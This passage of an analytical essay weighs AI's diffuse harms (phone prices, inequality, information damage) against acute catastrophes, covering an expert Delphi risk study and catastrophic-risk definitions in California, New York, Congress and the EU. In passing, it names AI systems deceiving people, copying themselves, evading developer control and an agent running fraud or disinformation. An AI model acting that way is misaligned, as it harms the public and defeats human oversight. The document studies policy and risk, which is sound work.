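The market for memory chips shows how AI can impose a small cost on a great many people who may never use it. Data centres and phones need memory from the same few manufacturers. In a forecast that Android Authority reported on December 3, 2026, the market research firm IDC says that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of available capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, and sales to fall by about 14%. It also expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

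Suppose, in round numbers, that people bought 1.25 billion phones in 2025 at an average of $450. A 14% fall in sales leaves 1.075 billion buyers, and a 29% rise in the average price costs each of them about $130 more, or $140 billion altogether. That is around $17 per person worldwide.

This total is too crude to use as it stands, because an average price also rises when cheap phones disappear. Suppose four phones sell at $150 and six at $650, for an average of $450. If three of the cheap ones are no longer sold, the average rises 29% to $579, even though no phone's price has changed. Sales here fall by 30%, about twice the drop IDC expects, so much of the real increase probably comes from higher prices. But the $140 billion leaves out the people who stop buying phones, who may lose the most.

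Memory manufacturers gain what phone buyers lose to higher memory prices, so the $140 billion is not a loss to the world as a whole either. Economists call this a pecuniary externality and treat it differently from pollution, because the price reflects the scarcity of memory and gives manufacturers a reason to build more factories. The shortage should ease when those factories open. Until then, money moves from phone buyers to chip companies and their shareholders. Buyers of the cheapest phones can least afford this. The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, estimates that even a basic internet phone costs the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries about half a month's income.

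An assessor has to weigh this against what people get from AI without paying for it. In 2025 Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, or some $97 billion a year for about 82 million users. Very little of this appears in GDP, since most people were using free versions. Such surveys are rough, and the answer might change if everyone gave up the tools at once, so that nobody fell behind.

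The $97 billion and the $140 billion are similar in size, but subtracting one from the other would hide that they mostly concern different people. An office worker in Chicago can easily gain more from a chatbot than the extra she pays for her next phone, while someone in rural Nigeria who can no longer afford a smartphone also loses access to chatbots.

William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators between 1948 and 2001 kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers. If AI follows that pattern, users will gain far more from it than AI companies do, even if those companies are worth trillions. However, the pattern was the result of competition, because rivals copied each invention and drove down its price.

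### Carvalho's extreme scenario

Carvalho begins with the possibility that competition fails. He contrasts his essay with *Power and Progress* (2023), in which Acemoglu and Simon Johnson expected AI to lower many people's wages without ending work. Carvalho asks what would happen if AI went much further, and describes a tail outcome in which a small elite controls the economy and most people are destitute or even dead. He thinks earlier automation is a poor guide to such a world, and offers the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism as the closest precedent.

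Economic concentration is one of three mechanisms that could amplify AI's effects to that point. Governments desperate for growth and afraid of rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, and the companies use this advantage to buy up energy, logistics and much else. Carvalho calls the result an "AI black hole". Because the technology matters for national security, the companies merge into the security state. They can then punish a country or a firm by cutting off its access to the systems it depends on.

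Another mechanism is the breakdown of democratic and egalitarian institutions. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Carvalho expects elites to do less for other people once they no longer need them. Elites would have reason to undo twentieth-century reforms and no reason to pay for a universal basic income. They might withdraw into self-sufficient "palace households" and stop feeling part of the same nation as everyone else.

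The remaining mechanism is a collapse in human productivity. Carvalho points out that human ability may decline, although people usually treat it as a fixed standard for judging progress towards human-level AI. If students expect a machine to outperform them, they have less reason to spend years learning a skill, and the next generation has fewer experts to learn from. Machines then overtake people sooner, partly because people have become less skilled.

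Carvalho notes that only the first mechanism depends on how well the leading companies are protected from competitors. So far that protection looks weak. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that models anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. But chips and data centres are much harder to copy than models, and a company that stays three months ahead might still win most customers.

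The second mechanism accounts for more of the result and has stricter requirements. All three are possible, but cheap AI alone does not meet any of them. First, machines have to replace nearly all useful labour, including physical work, because an elite that still needs nurses and electricians still depends on other people. Second, the elite has to act together, but real elites compete, and a politician who wants to defeat a rival can offer voters a share of the profits. Third, the change has to happen before voters use the power they still have.

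Evidence for the third mechanism is mixed, since students who got answers from a chatbot learned less, while students with a well-designed AI tutor learned more. A fall in human skill also wouldn't reduce total output if machines did the work better. Carvalho still thinks GDP could shrink dramatically. That seems to require that the machines' owners want much less than the population used to buy, and don't use the spare capacity for something else, such as an arms race.

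### Whether inequality brings instability

In cases less extreme than Carvalho's, inequality becomes catastrophic mainly if it leads people to fight or to give up on democracy. Bales's argument that a widening gap would weaken the state depends on this link, which researchers have studied for decades with conflicting results.

Alberto Alesina and Roberto Perotti compared 71 countries between 1960 and 1985 and found that more unequal ones had more unrest, including coups and political killings. But James Fearon and David Laitin found that poverty and weak government helped to predict where civil wars began between 1945 and 1999, while income inequality did not. Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Gleditsch later suggested that this was because ordinary measures of inequality compare individuals rather than ethnic groups. They found that civil wars were more likely where whole ethnic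 groups were much richer or poorer than the national average. As far as anyone can yet tell, the people who lose out from AI have age and education in common more than ethnicity, which makes civil war a less likely result.

Filipe Campante and Davin Chor found that in countries where schooling had expanded but jobs for educated people had not, protest was more common and leaders were more likely to lose power. They offered this as part of the explanation for the Arab Spring. If AI mainly closes entry-level office jobs, it could create the same mismatch for young graduates in richer countries.

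A slower danger is that elected leaders dismantle democracy from within. Eli Rau and Susan Stokes (2025) found that income inequality was among the strongest predictors of where this has happened in the twenty-first century. Even old, wealthy democracies were at risk if they were very unequal. The study compares countries, so it can't rule out that something else, such as weak parties or a history of discrimination, produces both inequality and such leaders.

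People's beliefs about inequality may matter more than its actual level. Vladimir Gimpelson and Daniel Treisman found that people in many countries were badly mistaken about how unequal their society was, and that their reports of conflict between rich and poor followed their beliefs rather than the official statistics. Damage to the information environment could therefore hide inequality or make it more likely to cause conflict.

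The closest historical test concerns the threshing machines that English farm workers attacked in the early 1830s. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used differences in soil to separate the machines' effect from other causes, and concluded that the machines were an important cause of the riots. There was less rioting where workers could find other jobs. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the riots were more likely to elect reformers in 1831. Parliament extended the vote the following year. Unrest over a labour-saving machine broadened British democracy because rulers were afraid of the people they had ignored. Carvalho's elite would have much less to fear from unrest, because it would have automated police and no need for workers.

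## Whether diffuse and acute harms can be put on one scale

Researchers measure AI's diffuse harms in shifted opinions, fewer job openings and lost income, while assessors usually measure a plague or a nuclear accident in deaths. An assessment that includes both needs a common scale, or a way to decide without one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) built a common scale and asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on it.

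### What the experts estimated

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Experts from 37 countries answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. The 24 risks were the categories in the AI Risk Repository of Slattery and colleagues. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

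For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. A table described every level in ten columns, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Harm was catastrophic if it meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as "authoritarian lock-in". The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

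These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | No new safeguards | 95% interval | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
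| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers systems that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" refers to the danger that companies or states racing one another will release unsafe systems. "Power centralisation" also covers the unfair distribution of benefits.

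Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic safeguards, all 24 stayed at 5% or more, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

The panel therefore rated some mostly diffuse harms almost as high as weapons. The intervals for weapons and for power centralisation overlap so much that the study doesn't show which is more likely to end in catastrophe. Safeguards seemed to help more against weapons, though Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk that starts with a higher estimate has further to fall. They described the safeguards only briefly, so experts may have had different policies in mind. One expert expected pragmatic measures to do little about concentrated power because they "target safety, not competition".

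A separate question asked all the experts to name the three risks that concerned them most, without using the scale. The experts most often named weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but twentieth by severity, so either the scale misses something about it that worries the experts, or they worry about it more than their own estimates justify.

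### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The panel also rated the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5. It rated AI users and other affected people, such as job applicants screened by an AI system, as the most vulnerable, with medians of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Suppliers of computing power and data were the least vulnerable, usually with a 2. Among sectors of the economy, the panel rated information, finance and national security as the most exposed. It gave arts and entertainment only a 2 or 3, which offers little support for concerns about culture in particular.

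The experts assigned responsibility mostly to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, with median ratings of 4 or 5 for most risks. Affected people received 2 or 3. The experts agreed most at the extremes. They reached consensus, defined as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median, on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" verdicts but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

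The responsibility rating combines who ought to act, who is able to, and who causes the harm. A government could get a 5 because it can pass laws, even if it didn't help cause the problem. One expert objected that blaming regulators for fraud is like blaming judges for crime. Another argued that chatbot makers are no more responsible for call-centre workers than solar-cell makers are for coal miners, and that call centres should be responsible for their own staff. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreements about responsibility as largely normative, so better data won't settle them.

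### What the scale counts

According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that publishes the study's data, experts who thought a risk could do several kinds of harm had to rate it by the most severe one. A risk therefore counts as catastrophic if any one of its harms reaches that level, and the figures don't show which harm the experts had in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may have imagined different causes or focused on the harm that was easiest to quantify. For power centralisation, one expert cited the ten largest companies' 38% share of the S&P 500 stock index. Another pictured big AI companies crushing younger rivals, at a cost to investors of up to $10 billion, which is only "severe" on the scale.

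The ten columns also cover the three disputed harms unevenly. The column for toxic and malicious content covers the information environment, since its worst level includes a "global breakdown of truth and trust". No column measures the distribution of income, so a shift of income from workers to owners can count as a loss to workers but not as greater inequality. Culture and skill have no column either. One expert who rated the "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort" ended up counting deaths in cars with self-driving features, reasoning that drivers had stopped paying attention. The study therefore can't show how bad a loss of cultural variety would be.

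Several of the 24 categories are causes of harm rather than kinds of harm. One expert raised their ratings for competitive dynamics after considering the disasters that could follow if developers cut corners on safety. Another gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it could lead to outcomes such as dangerous autonomous weapons. An engineered plague could therefore count under weapons, dangerous capabilities, competition and governance failure. Both experts' reasoning fits the view that diffuse harms matter because they make acute ones more likely, but it doesn't support the stronger view that diffuse harms are catastrophic in total.

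The average severity scores also treat every step between levels as equal. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that they are weighted averages of the levels 1 to 5. But the upper limits for financial loss at the first four levels are $10,000, $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion, so each step multiplies the loss by a hundred. Suppose one risk is certain to cost $10 million, which is level 3. Another has an even chance of costing nothing, which is level 1, or $100 billion, which is level 5. Both have an average severity of 3, but the expected cost is $10 million for the first and $50 billion for the second. False information scores 3.44 and weapons 3.49, so they look nearly equal even though the panel thought weapons far more likely to cause a catastrophe.

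### What a death is worth

If a million deaths and a $100 billion loss are equally bad, each death is equivalent to a $100,000 loss. Nobody on the team proposed that figure, but their two thresholds imply it. The US Department of Transportation values each death at over $13 million when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $13 million each, a million deaths would be equivalent to a $13 trillion loss, more than a tenth of the world's annual output, and a $100 billion loss would be equivalent to about 7,700 deaths.

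The implied dollar value of a death also varies within the scale. Level 3 ends at 99 casualties or $100 million, or about $1 million per death. Level 4 ends at a million deaths or $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues warn that the entries at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of one million.

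Other definitions imply very different prices for a death. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* on the public forecasting site Metaculus uses 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, and a second version has lower thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that asked about an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage.

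| Definition | Deaths | Money | Implied value of a death |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Saeri and colleagues | 1,000,000 | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Metaculus, lower thresholds | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| California's SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Metaculus, higher thresholds | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

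The highest price put on a life is 20,000 times the lowest. These differences affect how diffuse harms compare with acute ones, because a low price makes it easier for an economic loss to count as catastrophic than for a massacre. On the Delphi scale, an attack that killed 900,000 people would be only "severe" if experts counted only the deaths, while a $100 billion loss spread across the world would be "catastrophic". California's price is much closer to the one American regulators use.

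### A few dollars each

A loss of $1 billion is about $3 for each person in the United States. A loss of $100 billion is about $12 for each person in the world, or $2.40 a year over the study's five years. Almost any widely used product with a small drawback could cost people that much. AI's demand for memory may raise phone prices in 2026. That increase alone would pass the $100 billion threshold if the earlier rough estimate of $140 billion is right, although much of that is a transfer to chip manufacturers.

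One expert on the panel made the same objection, pointing out that if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the $100 billion loss would count as "catastrophic" even if society as a whole was flourishing. Saeri and colleagues had already raised the threshold from $10 billion after a trial run, because some of the risks were causing more damage than that every year. But a higher threshold would still have this problem, since even a $1 trillion loss is about $120 for each person in the world.

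A money threshold needs further conditions to separate catastrophes from ordinary costs. SB 53's single-incident clause is one, but it excludes every diffuse harm regardless of its size. Other conditions would exclude fewer:

- Subtracting gains from losses would remove most of the effect of memory prices, but it could also hide the ruin of a minority behind small benefits to everyone else.
- Counting only large individual losses, for example those above a month's income, would keep the unemployed engineers and drop the $12 losses. It would also suit people who think that trivial harms should never outweigh grave ones.
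- Counting only the part of a loss that AI adds would prevent an assessor from blaming AI for all the fraud or unemployment that already existed.

Forecasters have begun to estimate how much AI adds to losses from cybercrime. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast those losses under slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert forecast $25 billion under slow progress and $31 billion under rapid progress for 2026, $35 billion and $50 billion for 2028, and $46 billion and $70 billion for 2031. If losses grow linearly between these years, rapid progress would add about $70 billion from 2026 through 2030, relative to slow progress. Total reported losses under rapid progress would be well over $200 billion, so whether this harm passes a $100 billion threshold depends on whether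 the assessor counts all of it or only what faster AI progress adds.

### Belief and frequency

Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of what experts believe, "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They call 10% a reference level for comparing risks and note that small changes to the scale could move a risk across that level. Their public summary, MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is less carefully worded and says that 18 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%. The panel may also have leaned towards high estimates, because some experts volunteered, all of them rated the risks they specialised in, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a proven record do.

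Combining the 18 probabilities would be a mistake, because one disaster can fall under several categories and the risks share causes. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, treating them as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues say that they didn't estimate the combined probability and that catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

They also write that many risk management systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. They cite two examples, both American guidelines for dams, where a catastrophe usually means a flood that drowns people. Few engineers would accept a dam with a 10% chance of killing a million people, but we can infer little from that about whether a 10% chance of losing $12 per person is tolerable.

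Estimates were much lower in the forecasting tournaments that Saeri and colleagues mention, where the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was put at 0.01% to 0.35%. They say their own definition was more lenient, since one tournament required about 800 million deaths for an event to count as a catastrophe. In the newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's people by 2030 if progress was slow, and 1% if it was rapid.

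The same survey shows how much risk estimates depend on the definition of catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. For an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2050, the median was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. The same panel gave both sets of estimates for the same period, so different attitudes to AI can't explain the gap.

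Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, estimated a 9.7% chance that AI would cause a million deaths within ten years, a threshold closer to the Delphi study's. If the danger were constant, the chance over five years would be about 5%, roughly a quarter of the Delphi panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities. The Delphi panel could also count financial and political catastrophes, which may explain part of the difference.

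Samotsvety's members put the chance of a million deaths at anywhere from 1% to 40%. The highest estimate came from a member who gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it did and 20% if it didn't. The group combined its forecasts with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to high outliers than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average would be around 17%. The Delphi study used ordinary averages, so a minority of very worried experts could have raised its figures considerably.

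### Separate scales

The British government lists slow and sudden harms separately. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) rates the likelihood and impact of the most serious risks to the country, while its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 slower ones, including societal and economic risks. The foreword to the analysis contrasts immediate, acute risks with long-term challenges that "pose a sustained threat to our way of life".

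AI doesn't fit neatly on a list of either acute or chronic risks. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the government treats AI as a chronic risk. He added that the technology department has a separate register for the full range of AI risks, including scenarios where people lose control of an AI system.

If officials rate diffuse and acute harms on separate scales, they can take a slow harm seriously without saying how many lost jobs are as bad as a death. They can also compare some risks, because a risk that is worse than another on every scale is worse overall, however the scales are weighted. But separate scales aren't enough to decide how to divide a budget. If a government spends £50 million on local journalism when the same money would have prevented ten road deaths, it has in effect decided that the journalism is worth at least ten lives.

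A scale made for one kind of harm can be much more precise than an entry in a general table. To forecast damage to democracy, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how many of the ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would classify as authoritarian in 2040. Today it classifies two that way, China and Russia. The median expert expected little change overall, but gave about a 25% chance of at least two more if AI progress is rapid. Anyone can check the answer in 2040, but people could argue for years about whether "authoritarian lock-in" had happened.

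The Delphi study could likewise have asked for separate probabilities for each of its ten columns. That would have shown whether experts feared power centralisation because of lost money or lost elections. But 24 risks, ten columns and two scenarios make 480 sets of probabilities, far too many for one questionnaire. A smaller study of the few risks where the routes differ most would be more realistic.

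### Adding up harm over time

Epidemiologists can express some diffuse harms as deaths without putting a price on them. They estimate what share of deaths would not have happened without a given exposure, based on how common the exposure is and how much it raises the death rate. The World Health Organization uses calculations of this kind for its air pollution figures. If a share *p* of people are exposed and their death rate is *R* times that of everyone else, the share of all deaths due to the exposure is *p*(*R* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*R* − 1)).

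Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has led 30% of a population to distrust health advice, and that these people die in a pandemic at 1.5 times the rate of others. The formula attributes 13% of the deaths to the distrust. If the pandemic killed a million people, that would be 130,000 deaths, which an assessor could compare with the death toll of an attack. For the estimate to be reliable, both inputs must measure causal effects. People who distrust health advice may also differ in age or income, which could explain some of their higher death rate, and many would have distrusted the advice without AI.

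Harms that don't kill people need a unit other than deaths. The British Treasury lets officials measure them in life satisfaction, which surveys record from 0 to 10, and values one point for one person for one year at about £13,000 in 2019 prices. If AI lowered the satisfaction of a billion people by a hundredth of a point for a year, the total loss would be ten million points, or £130 billion. A person who dies with 40 years ahead of them at 7 out of 10 loses 280 points, assuming a life at zero is no better than being dead. Ten million points would then equal about 36,000 such deaths.

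An ordinary survey could not detect a loss of a hundredth of a point. Individual answers typically vary by about two points, so a study would need more than 600,000 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of finding a difference that small. A harm or benefit can therefore be large in total but too small per person to find in any sample that researchers are likely to recruit. An assessor who assumes an undetectable loss for a billion people has no better evidence for it than for an undetectable gain, and should report a range that includes both.

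### Warning signs agreed in advance

Some decisions don't require adding diffuse and acute harms together. *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, a paper from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), recommends choosing warning signs and thresholds before a harm becomes serious. Its suggested signs include job losses, lawsuits, fake content, impersonations, cyberattacks and demonstrations of dangerous AI abilities. It also asks who should watch for the signs and who should decide whether a risk is worth taking. The aim is to avoid the "boiling frog" problem, in which people respond to a gradual change only when it has become hard to reverse.

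Setting the threshold early matters because people's idea of normal changes. In 1995 the biologist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the natural level, so none of them saw the whole decline. Something similar could happen with trust in news or the number of entry-level jobs. A government that recorded today's levels and promised an inquiry if either fell by a fifth would at least notice the decline.

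Warning signs can be used to decide when to look more closely, but they don't show how bad a harm is or whether AI caused it. They can also be wrong. The economist Claudia Sahm devised a rule that signals a recession when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The rule had an excellent record, but it signaled a recession in summer 2024 and none followed. False alarms matter less if the agreed response is an inquiry than if it is a ban. People may also manipulate an indicator once it has consequences. For example, a company could reclassify its trainees to keep its reported number of entry-level jobs up.

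### Cumulative effects in environmental law

For decades, environmental lawyers have dealt with harms that build up from many small contributions. American regulations from 1978 required federal agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and foreseeable projects, whoever carried them out. Serious harm could come, in the words of the regulations, from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". The White House withdrew those regulations in 2025, but European Union law still requires developers of large projects to describe how their effects add to those of other existing or approved projects.

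An assessment of cumulative effects starts from whatever suffers the harm, such as a river's salmon, rather than from the proposed project. The assessors choose the area and period to consider, establish what condition the salmon were in before, and list everything that affects them, including dams, farms and fishing. Then they estimate how much more harm the salmon can bear and how much of that the project would cause. A small addition that would be harmless to a healthy population may be disastrous for one already close to its limit.

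American water law goes further and turns the limit into a budget. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency decided that Chesapeake Bay could take 185.9 million pounds of nitrogen a year, about a quarter less than it was receiving, and divided this amount among six states and the District of Columbia. The states had until 2025 to put the necessary measures in place, and they fell short. Everyone could see by how much without having to trace fish deaths to particular farms or weigh them against human lives.

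An assessor could treat local reporting or first jobs for graduates in the same way. The assessment would cover all AI systems together, along with other pressures such as interest rates or the loss of advertising to social media. Unlike tests of single models, it could show that one more product matters because reporting is already weak, even if the product would have done little damage twenty years ago.

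The method depends on knowing roughly how the harm grows with the pressure and how much harm is too much. Biologists can measure the oxygen that crabs and fish need and work back to a limit on nitrogen. Nobody yet knows how many reporters a town can lose before corruption goes unnoticed, or how few beginners a profession can hire before it runs short of experts. Researchers could study both, since towns have lost different numbers of reporters and professions have cut their training at different times. It isn't clear even in principle what would count as the limit for cultural variety.

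## Where laws and company policies draw the line

Most current rules specify in advance which harms count, which avoids the need to weigh diffuse harms against acute ones. American laws on catastrophic AI risk cover only single incidents that a model causes in one of a few listed ways. European Union law has a much wider definition that includes harm to society as a whole, but it requires the most work on four named risks.

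### California's single incident

SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property. According to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the harm must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of these things:

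- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with no meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose that over a year, thousands of people use one company's model to write fake reviews, invented local news and false health advice, and that readers lose $1.2 billion on products that don't work. The total is above the $1 billion threshold, and a court might agree that the loss was foreseeable and that the model materially contributed to it. But the users acted separately, and none of them caused anything close to $1 billion of damage, so the harm does not meet the requirement that it come from "a single incident".

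Even without those words, the law wouldn't cover it. People requested and posted the false content, so the model acted with human oversight, and it didn't help with a weapon or escape anyone's control. The result might be different if one AI agent ran the whole fraud by itself, because SB 53 lists "theft by false pretense" and a court might treat the agent's campaign as one incident. That is as close as the law comes to protecting the information environment. An agent that spent a year persuading people to distrust vaccines, without taking their money, would commit none of the listed crimes.

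The clause would also exclude 500 deaths in separate accidents caused by a chatbot's wrong answers about medicines, just as it would have excluded deaths from smoking.

The phrase "arising from a single incident" probably applies to deaths as well as property damage. A lawyer could argue that it limits only the property damage, because it directly follows "property". But the list of three routes is part of the same phrase, so if the phrase didn't apply to deaths, the law would cover every foreseeable way a model might contribute to 51 deaths, including the medicine accidents. The legislature is unlikely to have meant that, since its findings at the start of the act mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

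Most of the duties in SB 53 depend on this definition. The heaviest apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The law does not require any of these documents to mention jobs, trust or culture.

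From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to comply. The law doesn't require the department to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", which determines the harms that count.

### How New York came to copy California

New York's legislature began with a different definition. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, addressed "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property. The harm had to involve a weapon of mass destruction, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The harm didn't have to come from a single incident.

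That difference matters for fraud. If an AI agent carried out 100,000 separate frauds costing $10,000 each, the losses would total $1 billion. Under the original wording, a regulator could have argued for adding them up. That wording probably still wouldn't have covered the flood of fake reviews, because people directed it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the whole article. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026.

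The definition in New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) now matches California's almost word for word, including the single-incident requirement and the three routes. The amended law is broader in one respect, because the threshold fell from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. But the 100,000 frauds now count only if a court treats them as one incident. The state's Department of Financial Services has wide power to make rules under the act, but it can't remove the single-incident requirement, because the legislature wrote it into the statute.

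New York's RAISE Act does not bind developers yet because it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also passed a law on the most capable models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Proposals in Congress

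Congress has not enacted its own definition of catastrophic AI risk. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the draft covered workforce development and AI literacy as well as the most capable models. A bill can thus address diffuse harms without including them in its definition of catastrophic risk, as many defenders of the narrow definition recommend.

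In July, Obernolte introduced a bill on the most capable models, with Trahan among its sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adopts California's thresholds and single-incident requirement, and adds help with cyber weapons to the first route. It also puts a comma before "arising from a single incident", making clear that the phrase applies to deaths as well as property damage. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), confirms that reading.

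Like California's law, the bill doesn't count lost share value as property damage. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down American share prices. If a similar fake cost shareholders billions, the loss wouldn't count, even though it came from a single incident with a date and a cause.

The FRONTIER Act also contains a test that counts benefits more broadly than harms. Independent organisations would assess whether the largest developers had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The definition doesn't limit which benefits count, so an assessor could include a few minutes saved each day by every user. Only harms from single incidents count as catastrophic risk, so the assessment would leave out the losses if the same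 model led to fewer reporters or less skilled doctors.

The test can still be useful, because a serious chance of a plague should outweigh a great deal of convenience. But assessors who count either tiny gains or tiny losses have to count both. The bill would be more consistent if it allowed them to count only large and well-established benefits, or required them to subtract a model's diffuse harms from its diffuse benefits before weighing the result against the risk of catastrophe.

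Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The duty of care could cover diffuse harms if it applied to any foreseeable injury to the public, or exclude them if the senators adopted California's definition. Their choice would matter more than any state's, because a federal law that overrode state laws could leave the country with a single definition.

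### Europe's wide definition

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 3(65), such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss, and it doesn't require a specific incident. Recital 110, which explains the provision, mentions harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

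The definition also requires the risk to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A flood of false content seems to meet the other conditions easily, but it may fail this one, however much damage it does, if last year's free models can write fake reviews as well as the newest ones can. A loss of cultural variety has the same difficulty, since it depends more on how many people use a model than on how capable the model is.

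This condition suits laws about weapons, where a small improvement in a model might give an attacker something new, but it fits diffuse harms poorly because many of them come from ordinary abilities that billions of people use. Persuasion is an unclear case. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model to persuade can increase its persuasiveness more than making it larger does, so a developer with a modest model could also create the risk.

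The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the part on systemic risk. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts' chairs call the link to the most advanced capabilities "the core component" of the definition of systemic risk. They drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

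### How discrimination moved down the list

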